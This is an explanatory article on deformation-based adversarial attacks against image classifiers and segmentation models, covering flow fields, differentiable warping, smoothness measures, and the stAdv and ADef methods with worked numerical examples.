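# Deformation-based adversarial examples: attacking vision models with optimised image warps

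## What is a deformation-based adversarial example?

A deformation-based adversarial example is an image deliberately altered with a geometric warp so that a computer-vision model makes an error on it, while a person would still see the same thing. Most research on adversarial examples studies attacks that add faint noise to the pixels. A warp instead moves the image's content, for example by bending a pen stroke slightly or shifting the edge of a face by a pixel. Attackers find warps and noise in much the same way, by computing how small changes affect the model's output and using the result to adjust the image step by step. In a 2024 method that combines the two, the attacker first designs a warp, then searches for noise that has a similar effect inside the model.

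### Adding to pixels and moving them

Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a greyscale scan 28 pixels on a side. Each pixel holds a number between 0 (white) and 1 (black). An attacker can slightly raise some pixel values and lower others. If no pixel may change by more than 8/255 of the full range, about 3 per cent, parts of the background turn a barely visible grey and the strokes stay in place. The attacker can instead move the grey values, for instance by sliding the whole digit to the left or rotating it by a few degrees.

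*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) describes both noise and warps in a compact notation. Adding noise to an original image x gives y = x + r, where r holds the amount added at each pixel. Warping it gives y = x ∘ (id + τ), where id leaves every position as it is and τ is a flow field, a grid of two-dimensional vectors with one for each output pixel. The output pixel at position u takes its value from position u + τ(u) in the original. The whole image shifts if all the vectors are the same, and it can rotate, stretch or bend locally if they vary from place to place.

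The two alterations give very different results in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. Suppose one row of the scan crosses a vertical stroke and has the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. If the digit moves one pixel to the left, the row becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. Every vector in this flow field points to the right, because each output pixel takes its value from its right-hand neighbour. Two of the five pixels have changed by the entire range, about thirty-two times the 8/255 budget, but any reader would still call it the same digit. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) starts from the same observation that a one-pixel shift produces a large Euclidean distance between two images that look the same to a person. The paper connects this to a distinction from computer graphics, where lighting and material determine how bright a point is and geometry determines where it appears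 in the image. Noise attacks change only the brightness.

Any warp can also be described as noise r, the difference between the warped image and the original. But an attacker using noise keeps r small, whereas one using a warp keeps the flow field small, as measured, for example, by the length of its longest vector. A small warp can therefore produce an r far beyond any commonly used noise limit.

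### What an attacker may do and know

NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, describes adversarial examples as inputs that resemble an original sample but change the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong prediction, and untargeted if any wrong prediction will do. The resemblance is essential because an attacker who repaints a cat as a dog has shown nothing about the model, so someone must decide beforehand which changes are allowed.

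What counts as an adversarial example depends on the threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For warps the capabilities matter most, meaning which changes an attacker may make and how large they may be. The usual choice for images is the pixel-bounded perturbation, which is additive noise r that changes no pixel value by more than a set budget ε, written ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε. Carlini and colleagues call such budgets highly limited and an imperfect match for real threats, but still recommend work on them because a precise budget gives robustness a definite meaning. They also say that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the threat model the defence declared. An attack outside that model may show that the defence is of little practical use,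 but it does not refute the claim its designers made.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they know the model completely, including its parameters, and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about how it works and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST places gray-box attacks in between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. An attacker without full access to the target model can build an adversarial example on a substitute model they know fully, then try it on the target. The attack transfers if it also succeeds on the target.

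Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard procedure for finding pixel-bounded noise. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L) )

Here L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The sign of its gradient at a pixel shows whether raising or lowering that pixel's value would increase the loss. The attacker changes every pixel's value by a small amount α in the direction that increases the loss, uses the projection Π to bring any value outside the budget back to its edge, and repeats the process. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel whose value changes in the same direction every time reaches its limit after four steps.

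Adversarial training brings this attack into the training of the model. At each stage the developer searches for the worst permitted noise against the current model, then updates the model so that it gives the right answer on the noisy images. Mądry and colleagues express this as a nested problem,

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label, and S for the set of permitted perturbations. The formula works for any S, and the training prepares the model for whatever S contains. Mądry and colleagues filled it with pixel-bounded noise and named more comprehensive notions of visual similarity as a direction for future research. A one-pixel slide of a black-on-white digit falls outside their S.

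### Features, prompts and masks

A classifier, which assigns one label to an image, is the simplest model to attack, and the attacker need not aim at the label. An image encoder is the part of a network that converts pixels into a long list of numbers, the features, from which later parts compute the answer. Feature distance is the difference between two images as measured on those numbers. A common version is one minus cosine similarity:

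d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a and b are the feature lists of the two images. The distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. Their overall magnitude plays no part.

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) used feature distance to build an attack. They searched for faint noise that would bring a source image's features close to those of an unrelated guide image, measured by Euclidean distance at one chosen layer of the network. They typically limited the change in each pixel value to 10 levels out of 255. A person still sees the source image, but the later layers of the network receive features that resemble the guide's.

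Features matter especially in promptable segmentation. A segmentation model outlines objects by producing a mask, which marks each pixel as inside or outside the object. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Segment Anything Model (SAM), developed at Meta, which outlines the object picked out by a prompt. The prompt can be a click, a box, a rough mask or, in early trials, text. A large image encoder processes the image once and stores its features. A small prompt encoder converts the prompt into numbers, and a light decoder combines these with the stored features to produce a mask, M = g(f(I), h(P)), where I is the image, P the prompt, f the image encoder, h the prompt encoder and g the decoder. Once the features exist, each new prompt takes about 50 milliseconds in a web browser. A click can be ambiguous, since a point on a shirt may mean the shirt or the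 person wearing it, so SAM can return several masks for one prompt, each with an estimate of its quality. Its successor *SAM 3* (2025) also accepts short noun phrases and example images, and returns a mask for every matching object.

The weak spot in this design is the shared encoder. An attacker can't know where a future user will click, but every prompt for a given image uses the same stored features, so noise that distorts those features can spoil masks for prompts the attacker never tried.

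A predicted mask can be partly correct, so researchers score it by its overlap with the correct mask. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two masks share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Two masks of 100 pixels each that share 60 pixels cover 140 between them, which gives an IoU of 60/140, or about 0.43. Identical masks score 1, and masks with no pixels in common score 0. An attack on a segmentation model tries to minimise the IoU between the model's mask and the correct one.

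### Direct warp attacks and simulated deformation

In a direct warp attack, the attacker gives the warped image to the model. The image must also pass for the original to a person, so the attacker keeps the flow field small and smooth. The attacker does not limit how much any single pixel value changes.

In a simulated deformation, the attacker submits the original image with pixel-bounded noise added and nothing moved. To find this noise, the attacker warps a copy of the image (the deformed target), runs it through an encoder to obtain its features, and then searches for noise that gives the original similar features. Lu, Yang and Wang (2024) devised the method for SAM and related models in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, with a default noise budget of 8/255. Their "attacker" is someone who wants to stop strangers from cutting objects out of a picture, such as an artist protecting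 a painting. The deformed target can be much rougher than a direct warp attack would allow, with patches of the image visibly out of place, because no viewer has to accept it as the original.

Simulated deformation is therefore also a pixel-bounded attack. If a developer claims that a model withstands all noise up to 8/255, a successful simulated deformation within that limit would refute the claim. A successful direct warp attack would not, by the rule of Carlini and colleagues, because the developer claimed nothing about warps. A successful simulated deformation also doesn't show that the model makes mistakes on warped images, since the attacker did not submit one. Simulated deformation is best compared with other noise under the same ε, and a direct warp attack with other warps under the same limit on the flow field. A direct comparison of the two attacks' success rates would mostly reflect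 what each attacker was allowed to do.

### Where the methods came from

Methods for warping images inside neural networks predate the attacks. In *Spatial Transformer Networks*, Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015) introduced a network module that rotates, stretches or bends its input and can be adjusted by ordinary gradient training. They meant it to help recognition by bringing objects into a standard pose. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) examined small rotations and translations as a way to make classifiers err, and in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) used gradients to search for small geometric transformations that change a classifier's decision. They searched affine and projective transformations, which are described by only six and eight numbers respectively for the whole image. The first optimised attacks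 with a free-form flow field, which has two numbers for every pixel (1,568 for an MNIST digit), were published in 2018 by Xiao and colleagues and by Alaifari and colleagues, though the method in *ADef* goes back to Gauksson's 2017 master's thesis. In 2024 Lu and colleagues created the deformed target by combining the flow field with the kind of feature target that Sabour and colleagues had used.

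## How is a warp made differentiable, and how is its size measured?

To improve a warp step by step, an attacker needs to know how a small change in each flow vector would alter the model's loss. For an attack that adds noise, the gradient with respect to the pixel values is enough. A flow vector affects the loss indirectly, by changing the position from which an output pixel takes its value. The attacker therefore also needs a formula that gives pixel value as a function of position and has a usable gradient.

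### Reading from between the pixels

In backward sampling, the program reads each output pixel's value from the original image. If it instead moved each original pixel to its new position, some output pixels would receive no value where the image stretches, and others would receive more than one where it compresses.

Papers differ on which way the vectors point. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, subtract the vector from the output position, whereas Alaifari and colleagues add it, so the same vectors move the content in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues describe their vectors as running from a pixel in the original to its destination, although the sampler they adopt reads backward, from the output to the original. The arrows in a printed flow field can therefore point with or against the movement.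 Papers also differ on how they handle the border. Alaifari and colleagues allow only flow fields whose read positions stay inside the image, while Morle and Zaffino (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Dynamic Sampling Networks*, fill the outside with zeros, which can pull black edges into the picture.

A read position usually falls between pixels. Rounding it to the nearest pixel would give a valid image but a useless gradient, because a small nudge changes nothing until the position crosses a midpoint, where the value jumps. Bilinear interpolation instead takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, with more weight on the nearer ones. For the read position p = u + τ(u), the output value is

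y(u) = Σ_q x(q) · (1 − |p₁ − q₁|) · (1 − |p₂ − q₂|)

where q runs over the four neighbours of p, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark horizontal and vertical coordinates. Call the neighbours' values A (top left), B (top right), C (bottom left) and D (bottom right), and let p lie a fraction s of the way across and t of the way down. The formula becomes

y = (1 − s)(1 − t)A + s(1 − t)B + (1 − s)tC + stD

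and differentiating it gives

∂y/∂s = (1 − t)(B − A) + t(D − C)

∂y/∂t = (1 − s)(C − A) + s(D − B)

Each derivative is an average of two brightness differences, taken across the cell for s and down it for t.

Suppose A = 0.1, B = 0.9, C = 0.3 and D = 0.7, with s = 0.25 and t = 0.5. The four weights are 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125, so the output pixel's value is 0.35. The horizontal derivative is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the vertical one is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the read position moves 0.1 pixel to the right, the value rises by 0.06, to 0.41. Now suppose the model's loss rises by 2 for each unit of brightness at this output pixel. The loss then has a slope of 1.2 horizontally and 0.2 vertically, so an attacker who wants to increase it moves the read position mostly to the right.

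### Why the gradient lies on edges

The general rule behind this example is

∂L/∂τ(u) = ∂L/∂y(u) · ∇x(u + τ(u))

The first factor is the gradient that a noise attack uses, and the second is the slope of the original image at the read position. All channels of a colour image share one flow vector, so the program computes this product for each channel and adds the results.

If A, B, C and D are equal, both derivatives are zero. Moving the sampling point within a flat patch doesn't change the output pixel, so the attacker gets no direction for that pixel's vector, however sensitive the model is to the pixel's brightness. Large gradients need both a steep change in brightness and a sensitive model, which is why the flow fields of Alaifari and colleagues concentrate on the edges in an image. The slope also points across an edge, so sliding a long straight stroke lengthwise changes almost nothing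 except at its ends.

Bilinear interpolation is an imperfect guide for optimisation, partly because its slope changes abruptly when the read position crosses a pixel. At a whole-number position, the left and right slopes can therefore differ. Jaderberg and colleagues handle these kinks with sub-gradients, which in effect means choosing one slope from the range between the two. If an attack starts with a flow field of zeros, every read position is initially on such a kink.

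The other weakness is that the gradient depends only on the four nearest pixels. A dark line three pixels away has no influence on it, even if moving that far would help. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation*, replaced the bilinear slope with an estimate from a wider area. They sampled the image at eight random points near each read position, fitted a plane to the values and used the plane's slope as the gradient. In a network that aligns images before classifying them, this reduced the error rate by a relative 14.6 per cent, even when the image was not shrunk. The short reach probably matters less for a direct warp attack, which often needs to move content by less than a pixel.

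At sub-pixel scales, interpolation blurs the image as well as moving it. When a row with the values 0, 1, 0 moves by half a pixel, two neighbouring values of 0.5 replace the single 1. Petrini and colleagues applied random smooth warps to images and found that the measured sensitivity of networks depended on the interpolation method until the typical displacement reached about one pixel. Some of the effect of a sub-pixel warp may therefore come from resampling.

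### How many numbers describe a warp

The most flexible option is one vector per pixel, or 100,352 numbers for a 224 by 224 image. Such a field can bend one eyelash and leave the rest of a face unchanged. It can also scramble neighbouring pixels, which no movement of a real object would do. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, found that per-pixel attacks tended to shuffle pixels locally, especially where colours change sharply, however heavily smoothness was weighted. The attacks seldom changed an object's overall shape.

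An affine warp applies the same two equations to every pixel:

p₁ = a·u₁ + b·u₂ + c

p₂ = d·u₁ + e·u₂ + f

An affine warp leaves the image unchanged when a = e = 1 and the other parameters are zero. Other values shift, rotate, scale or skew the image, but straight lines stay straight and parallel lines stay parallel. A projective warp can also make parallel lines converge, as a change of viewpoint does. The gradient for c, the horizontal shift, is the sum of the horizontal gradients at all the pixels. Gradients that favour opposite movements cancel, so the sum may miss a sensitive spot that a per-pixel field could exploit. Sun and colleagues add a per-pixel field to an affine warp in a single sampling grid, so an attack can rotate the whole image and disturb details at the same time.

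Splines lie between these extremes. The attacker moves a few control points, and a formula spreads their movement smoothly over the pixels. A thin-plate spline adds to an affine map a weighted sum of terms U(r) = r² ln r, one for each control point, where r is the distance to that point. Solving a small system of linear equations gives the weights. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) warps radar images using nine control points in a three-by-three grid, or 18 numbers. It allows the central point, which covers the target, less movement than the other eight. Such a warp can bulge or bend an object, but it can't alter only one small detail, because each control point influences the entire image.

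With cubic B-splines, a control point affects only an area four grid spacings wide and four high, as *Nonlinear Image Registration and Pixel Classification Pipeline* explains in a method for aligning tissue images. Along one axis, the weights at a control point are 1/6 for the previous point, 4/6 for the point itself and 1/6 for the next. In two dimensions, the point's own weight is (4/6)², or about 0.44, so if it alone moves by 3 pixels, the image there moves by about 1.3. The gradient for a control point is the weighted sum of the pixel gradients in its neighbourhood, using these same weights. Friedrich, Bieder and colleagues (2026) apply this rule in three dimensions to deform skull scans in *AutoFFS*.

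The spacing of the control points determines how fine a B-spline warp can be. *Landmark matching and B-spline implicit neural representations for diffusion-weighted imaging distortion correction* compared spacings from 5 to 40 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) for correcting distorted brain scans. Spacings of 30 and 40 gave the best results, while 5 and 10 produced false deformations. An attacker might welcome such deformations, but a fine grid also brings back some of the freedom to scramble the image.

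More flexible warps do not always help an attacker. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) used random warps to help find adversarial noise that transfers between models. At their best settings, thin-plate splines gave success rates below 75 per cent and dense elastic warps below 70 per cent. Both were well below the rate for the paper's own perspective transformation, which keeps straight lines straight. This comparison tested warps only as an aid to finding noise, so it does not show which type works best as a direct attack.

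A neural network can also predict the flow. Jaderberg and colleagues already used a small network to choose the transformation for each input, which could output affine, projective or thin-plate parameters. Such a network can only produce warps that its output format allows and that it has learned to find, but it produces a warp for a new image in one pass, with no search. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) trains a segmentation model against a network that predicts a warp for each image, and applies the same flow to the correct mask so that image and mask still match. All offsets start at zero, which lets the model learn from undistorted images first. Morle and Zaffino found that networks which predict their own sampling offsets are prone to exploding gradients. The offsets can grow until every read position lies outside the image and the output is blank.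 Starting with small offsets removed one of the two causes they identified.

### Measuring the size of a flow field

Alaifari and colleagues measure the size of a flow field τ by the length of its longest vector, ‖τ‖_T = max over u of ‖τ(u)‖. If this is 1, each output pixel takes its value from a point at most one pixel away. The measure does not capture how neighbouring vectors relate to each other.

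Total variation adds up the differences between the warp's vectors at neighbouring pixels, TV(τ) = Σ ‖τ(u) − τ(v)‖, where u and v are neighbours. Xiao and colleagues include it as a penalty in their attack. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, instead set a hard limit γ on how much any two neighbouring vectors may differ in each coordinate.

Variance measures how far the vectors spread around their average, so it is low whenever the whole image moves together. Morle and Zaffino use it to check whether a network layer has learned a real warp or merely a shift. Lu and colleagues penalise a close relative, the summed distance of the vectors from their mean. Bending energy averages the squared second derivatives of the flow, which in two dimensions gives

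E = average over u of ( ‖∂²τ/∂u₁²‖² + 2‖∂²τ/∂u₁∂u₂‖² + ‖∂²τ/∂u₂²‖² )

The measures can disagree widely. The table shows this for six neighbouring pixels in the middle of a row, whose vectors point only left or right, with positive numbers for right. It counts each neighbouring pair once for total variation and uses the average squared second difference for bending energy.

| Flow over six pixels | Largest displacement | Total variation | Variance | Bending energy |
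|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even stretch: 1, 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6, −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Swapped neighbours: 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 16 |

The three flows have the same largest displacement, although the third makes each pair of pixels trade places. Ruoss and colleagues show that such small but uneven flows can leave an image visibly pixelated. Largest displacement can also be high when the image still looks natural. Turning a 224-pixel image by 5 degrees about its centre moves the corners by about 14 pixels, yet neighbouring vectors differ by less than a tenth of a pixel. Bending energy is zero for the stretch, as it is for any affine warp, so a penalty on bending alone would let an attacker rotate or enlarge the picture by any amount.

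The units of displacement also need checking. Jaderberg and colleagues use coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the image, so a displacement of 0.3 is about 34 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, rather than 0.3 pixels.

Gaussian smoothing constrains the flow but doesn't measure its size. The attacker averages each vector with its neighbours, giving nearby ones more weight, and the filter's standard deviation σ sets how far the averaging reaches. Alaifari and colleagues tested several values of σ on Inception-v3, an image classifier, and counted an attack as successful if the longest vector was at most 3 pixels. Without smoothing, 99.1 per cent of attacks succeeded, with an average largest displacement of 0.53 pixel. At σ = 8, the success rate fell to 67.5 per cent and the average largest displacement among the successes rose to 1.17 pixels. A smooth flow moves an edge's surroundings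 along with the edge, so it can't target sensitive pixels as precisely. The fall in success also reflects the 3-pixel limit, which applies equally to wide, gentle movements and sharp, local ones.

### Folding

A warp folds when it reverses the order of neighbouring points, so that part of the picture appears mirrored, often with some content repeated. In one dimension the read position u + τ(u) must increase from each pixel to the next. In two dimensions the equivalent test is that the Jacobian determinant, which measures how the warp scales a tiny area and whether it flips it over, stays positive:

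(1 + ∂τ₁/∂u₁)(1 + ∂τ₂/∂u₂) − (∂τ₁/∂u₂)(∂τ₂/∂u₁) > 0

On a pixel grid, a program must estimate these derivatives from differences, and the usual estimate, the central difference, can miss folds. The warp with swapped neighbours in the table reads from positions 2, 1, 4, 3, 6 and 5. A central difference at the second pixel compares the first with the third and gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, the same as for an unwarped image. A one-sided difference between the first two pixels gives 1 − 2 = −1, and the negative value reveals the fold. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On Finite Difference Jacobian Computation in Deformable Image Registration*, show that a two-dimensional warp needs four one-sided checks at every pixel, one for each combination of forward and backward differences.

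A penalty on total variation discourages folds but doesn't rule them out. The limit γ of Ruoss and colleagues rules them out if it is below half a pixel. Each derivative then lies between −γ and γ, so all four determinants are at least (1 − γ)² − γ² = 1 − 2γ, which is positive. For B-splines, the attacker can prevent folds by limiting how far the control points move. *Improving Intensity-Based Lung CT Registration Accuracy Utilizing Vascular Information* keeps their displacement below the grid spacing divided by about 2.48, which guarantees a fold-free warp in three dimensions. With a spacing of 16 voxels, this allows about 6.5 voxels of movement along each axis. The documentation of TorchIO, a library for medical images, warns that folding is possible beyond half the spacing, or 8 voxels here.

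A velocity field allows larger movements without folds. It gives each point a speed and direction instead of a final displacement, and the program moves the points along the field in many steps, each too short to cause a fold. *TraceTrans* (2025), a method for predicting the results of surgery, uses a network to output a velocity field, then integrates it in this way. A velocity field gives less direct control over the warp's size. The paper on *MMORF*, a tool for aligning brain scans, notes that the program must complete the integration before it can calculate how much the warp distorts the image.

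### Why flow size is not a distance between images

A distance between two images should depend only on the images and should be zero when they are identical. No measure of the flow field meets this requirement, because different flows can produce the same image, as Alaifari and colleagues remark. In the blank corner of a scanned digit, for example, a pixel stays white whether its flow vector has length 0 or 5. Shifting a striped wallpaper pattern by one full stripe period also leaves the image unchanged away from the borders.

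The size of the smallest flow that turns one image into another is not a true distance either, because it is not symmetric. If every output pixel takes its value from the same white pixel, a digit becomes a blank image, but no flow can turn a blank image back into a digit. A reported flow size describes the particular warp that an attacker found, and a smaller one might have produced the same image.

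### From displacement to pixel change

For a small movement, the change in a pixel's value is approximately the slope of the image times the displacement:

r(u) = x(u + τ(u)) − x(u) ≈ ∇x(u) · τ(u)

At a fairly sharp edge, where brightness changes by 0.5 per pixel, a noise budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) allows a movement across the edge of only 0.031/0.5, or about 0.06 pixel. Where brightness changes by 0.05 per pixel, the same budget allows about 0.6 pixel, and where brightness is constant it sets no limit. A pixel budget therefore restricts movement most at edges, where the gradient with respect to the warp is largest.

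Alaifari and colleagues report that in their attack on ResNet-101, a classifier for photographs, the largest displacement averaged 0.56 pixel and the largest change in any pixel value averaged 0.19, about six times 8/255. On one of their MNIST classifiers, the averages were 1.20 pixels and 0.75. Digits have steep edges between black and white, so each pixel of movement changes their brightness more.

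The approximation becomes unreliable once the read position moves past the nearest pixels. In a row of alternating values 0, 1, 0, 1, a shift of one pixel changes every value by 1, and a shift of two pixels restores the original row. Ruoss and colleagues avoid the approximation by calculating the lowest and highest values that each pixel can reach within the allowed displacement. In their example, a pixel with value 0.5 can take any value from 0.25 to 0.75 if its read position can move up to half a pixel in each direction.

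Such ranges overstate what a warp can do because they treat each pixel independently and so include combinations that no smooth flow could produce. Ruoss and colleagues exclude some of these combinations by adding constraints between neighbouring vectors. Pixel-bounded noise can make changes that no warp can, such as adding a faint pattern to an evenly grey wall.

Two perturbations that change the pixels equally can also affect a model differently. Petrini and colleagues compared random smooth warps with random noise of the same average Euclidean size. Before training, modern image classifiers responded about equally to both. After training, the squared change in their output was generally between ten and a hundred times smaller for the warps than for the noise. These were typical warps, so the result may not hold for the worst-case warps that an attacker searches for.

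## How does an optimised warp fool an image recogniser?

A random smooth warp disturbs a trained classifier far less than random noise of the same size, but an attacker can use the gradient of the loss to search for warps that fool it. Two methods for doing this were published in 2018. stAdv, by Xiao and colleagues, uses a general-purpose optimiser to minimise the sum of the warp's roughness and the classifier's error, measured against the label the attacker wants. ADef, by Alaifari and colleagues, repeatedly calculates the smallest warp that should change the classifier's answer, applies it and checks the result.

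### stAdv: error plus roughness

A classifier computes one score per class, the logit, and answers with the class whose logit is highest. In stAdv the attacker picks a wrong class t and searches for a flow field τ that minimises

max( max over i ≠ t of g_i − g_t , 0 ) + λ · TV(τ)

where g_i is the logit of class i for the warped image, TV is the total variation of the flow, and λ is a fixed weight.

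The first part is the margin loss, which is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. For example, if the image shows a 3, the target is 8, and the logits are 8.0 for class 3, 6.5 for class 5 and 2.0 for class 8, the margin loss is 6.0. A step that reduces it raises the logit for class 8 or lowers the one for class 3. If later steps bring the three logits to 5.1, 5.4 and 4.9, class 5 now has the highest logit and the loss is 0.5, so the next step raises the logit for class 8 or lowers the one for class 5.

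Once the target class's score matches the highest score among the other classes, the margin loss is zero, and it stays zero if the target's score rises further. The optimiser can then reduce the total loss only by smoothing the flow, which it can do until the target's score is about to drop below another class's. The finished images therefore tend to lie close to the border between two classes, where the classifier gives its wrong answer with little confidence.

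Xiao and colleagues set λ to 0.05 in their main experiments. Their sum counts every pair of neighbouring pixels twice, so an even stretch over six pixels, with vectors running from 1 to −1, adds 0.2 to the total. Six pixels that swap places in pairs add 1.0, so the optimiser accepts such a scramble only if it gains at least one logit.

The optimiser is L-BFGS, which uses the last few gradients to estimate the loss's curvature. This gives better step directions than the latest gradient alone. A line search then shortens each step until the loss falls far enough.

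On three undefended MNIST classifiers, the attack produced the chosen wrong digit in 99.95, 99.98 and 100 per cent of cases. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, it succeeded in 99.6 per cent of cases against a ResNet-32 and 98.8 per cent against a much larger wide ResNet-34. It succeeded much less often against adversarially trained versions of these networks. The attacker had full access to each model, and the experiments set no upper limit on the flow. A success therefore means that the optimiser found some warp that caused the chosen error, whether or not a person would accept the resulting image.

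In the flow fields that Xiao and colleagues plot, the longest vectors lie along the outlines of digits and objects, sometimes pointing in different directions along the same edge. Brightness changes steeply at edges, which makes them a good place for small movements, but this doesn't explain why the attack uses some edges and not others. In one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, nearly 90 per cent of the flow falls on a mountain bike that appears among other objects. The model's answer presumably depends less on the other objects, even though they also have outlines. When the target changes from goldfish to Maltese dog to tabby cat, the vectors change direction but stay in roughly the same area.

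Xiao and colleagues also drew heat maps of the regions that contributed most to a classifier's answer. For a photograph of a cinema, the map covered both a tower and the building. After a warp attack with the target label "missile", it covered only the tower. Noise attacks with the same target shifted the map in much the same way, so the shift is not specific to warps.

### ADef: the smallest flow that should work

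ADef starts with two classes, the correct class l and a wrong class k. Let F_l(x) and F_k(x) be their logits, and let f(x) = F_k(x) − F_l(x). While the classifier is right, f(x) is negative. The attacker wants a small flow that raises it to zero.

For a small flow, the change in f is approximately linear:

f(x ∘ (id + τ)) ≈ f(x) + Σ_u d(u) · τ(u)

Here d(u) is the gradient of f with respect to the flow vector at pixel u. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives

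Σ_u d(u) · τ(u) = −f(x)

This is one equation with two unknowns for every pixel, so it has infinitely many solutions. Alaifari and colleagues take the least-squares solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared vector lengths. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left-hand side is at most ‖d‖ · ‖τ‖, so no solution can have a norm ‖τ‖ below −f(x)/‖d‖. A flow reaches this minimum only if it is a multiple of d, which leaves

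τ(u) = −f(x) · d(u) / Σ_v ‖d(v)‖²

If f(x) = −1 and three pixels with gradients 2, 1 and 0 can move only horizontally, ADef divides each gradient by 5, the sum of their squares, to get flow vectors of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The predicted gain is 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1, as required. Moving the first pixel alone would take a vector of 0.5. Moving the first two pixels by one third each would also gain 1, and the longest vector would be one third instead of 0.4. ADef's flows are therefore not quite the smallest possible by the measure that Alaifari and colleagues use.

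The raw solution can be jagged, so ADef smooths it with a Gaussian filter S. Filtering τ afterwards would spoil the equation that τ has to satisfy. ADef instead filters the gradient once to get α = S d, filters again, and rescales:

τ(u) = −f(x) · (Sα)(u) / Σ_v ‖α(v)‖²

The rescaling is correct because S is symmetric, so Σ d · Sα = Σ Sd · α = Σ ‖α‖². The smoothed flow therefore gives the same predicted gain as the raw one.

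One such step rarely lands exactly on the border, because the linear formula is approximate. ADef warps the image, recomputes the gradient on the result and repeats until the classifier errs. If the image ends up on the border, ADef lengthens the total flow by 10 per cent for photographs or 20 per cent for digits. Each repeat interpolates an already interpolated image, which can blur it. Alaifari and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids this by adding up the flows from all the steps and warping the original once.

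At every step, ADef can calculate a flow for each of several wrong classes and choose the flow whose longest vector is shortest. The experiments on digits used all nine wrong classes, while those on photographs used only the class with the second-highest probability. That class is usually an easier target than the arbitrary ones in stAdv.

On ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, ADef fooled Inception-v3 in 98.9 per cent of cases and ResNet-101 in 99.8 per cent, with no vector longer than 3 pixels. It needed about four steps on average. The MNIST rates were 99.9 and 99.5 per cent under the same limit, which is looser for digits because 3 pixels are almost 11 per cent of the width of a 28-pixel scan but only about 1 per cent of a 299-pixel photograph. Alaifari and colleagues note that some of the warped digits had begun to resemble the wrong class, such as a 4 whose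 top had curved towards the shape of a 9.

The size of the warp needed to reach a wrong class varies a great deal. For one handwritten 9, the flow that made the classifier label it a 4 had a longest vector of 0.57 pixels, while labelling it a 1 took 2.53 pixels. ADef can also push photographs into unlikely classes. In one example, a warp makes ResNet-101 assign an image to the label it had ranked least likely of 1,000.

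### What smoothing costs the attacker

ADef's success rate on Inception-v3 fell mostly with the wider smoothing filters. It was 99.1 per cent without smoothing, 95.9 per cent at σ = 2, 86.7 per cent at σ = 4 and 67.5 per cent at σ = 8. Over the same range, the average largest change in a pixel value rose from 0.16 to 0.37.

Smoothing can require a larger warp when neighbouring pixels have opposing gradients. If a row of six pixels has the gradients 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, and f(x) is again −1, the longest vector without smoothing is 3/18, or about 0.17 pixel. It is still 0.17 with a filter that gives each pixel half the weight and each neighbour a quarter. If the gradients are instead 0, 0, 3, −3, 0, 0, the longest unsmoothed vector is still 0.17, but the longest smoothed one is 0.25, because the filter averages the 3 and the −3 against each other and shifts much of the movement to pixels whose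 gradient is zero.

The steep fall at larger σ suggests that the gradients in real photographs often oppose each other over short distances. If so, much of a classifier's weakness to warps would come from fine, local movements that a broad bend of the picture can't reproduce. Still, a flow smoothed over a width of 8 pixels fooled the classifier on two thirds of the photographs.

The other third may still be vulnerable, because the 3-pixel limit also excludes some smooth warps that are hard to see. Alaifari and colleagues show an image of a recreational vehicle for which the attack counts as a failure at σ = 8 for this reason, and they call the limit rather conservative for smooth flows. The reported averages cover only successful attacks, so they understate how much larger the flows became.

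### One flow for many images, and flows for part of an image

Both attacks compute a new flow for each image. In *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020) looked for a single flow that fools a classifier on most images. Such a flow can't follow the outlines of any particular object, so it has to exploit whatever edges lie beneath it. The method trains a generator network that takes random numbers and outputs one flow field and one noise pattern, then rescales both to fixed limits. The limit for the flow is a typical difference of 0.1 pixel between neighbouring vectors, above which straight lines in some images began to look bent.

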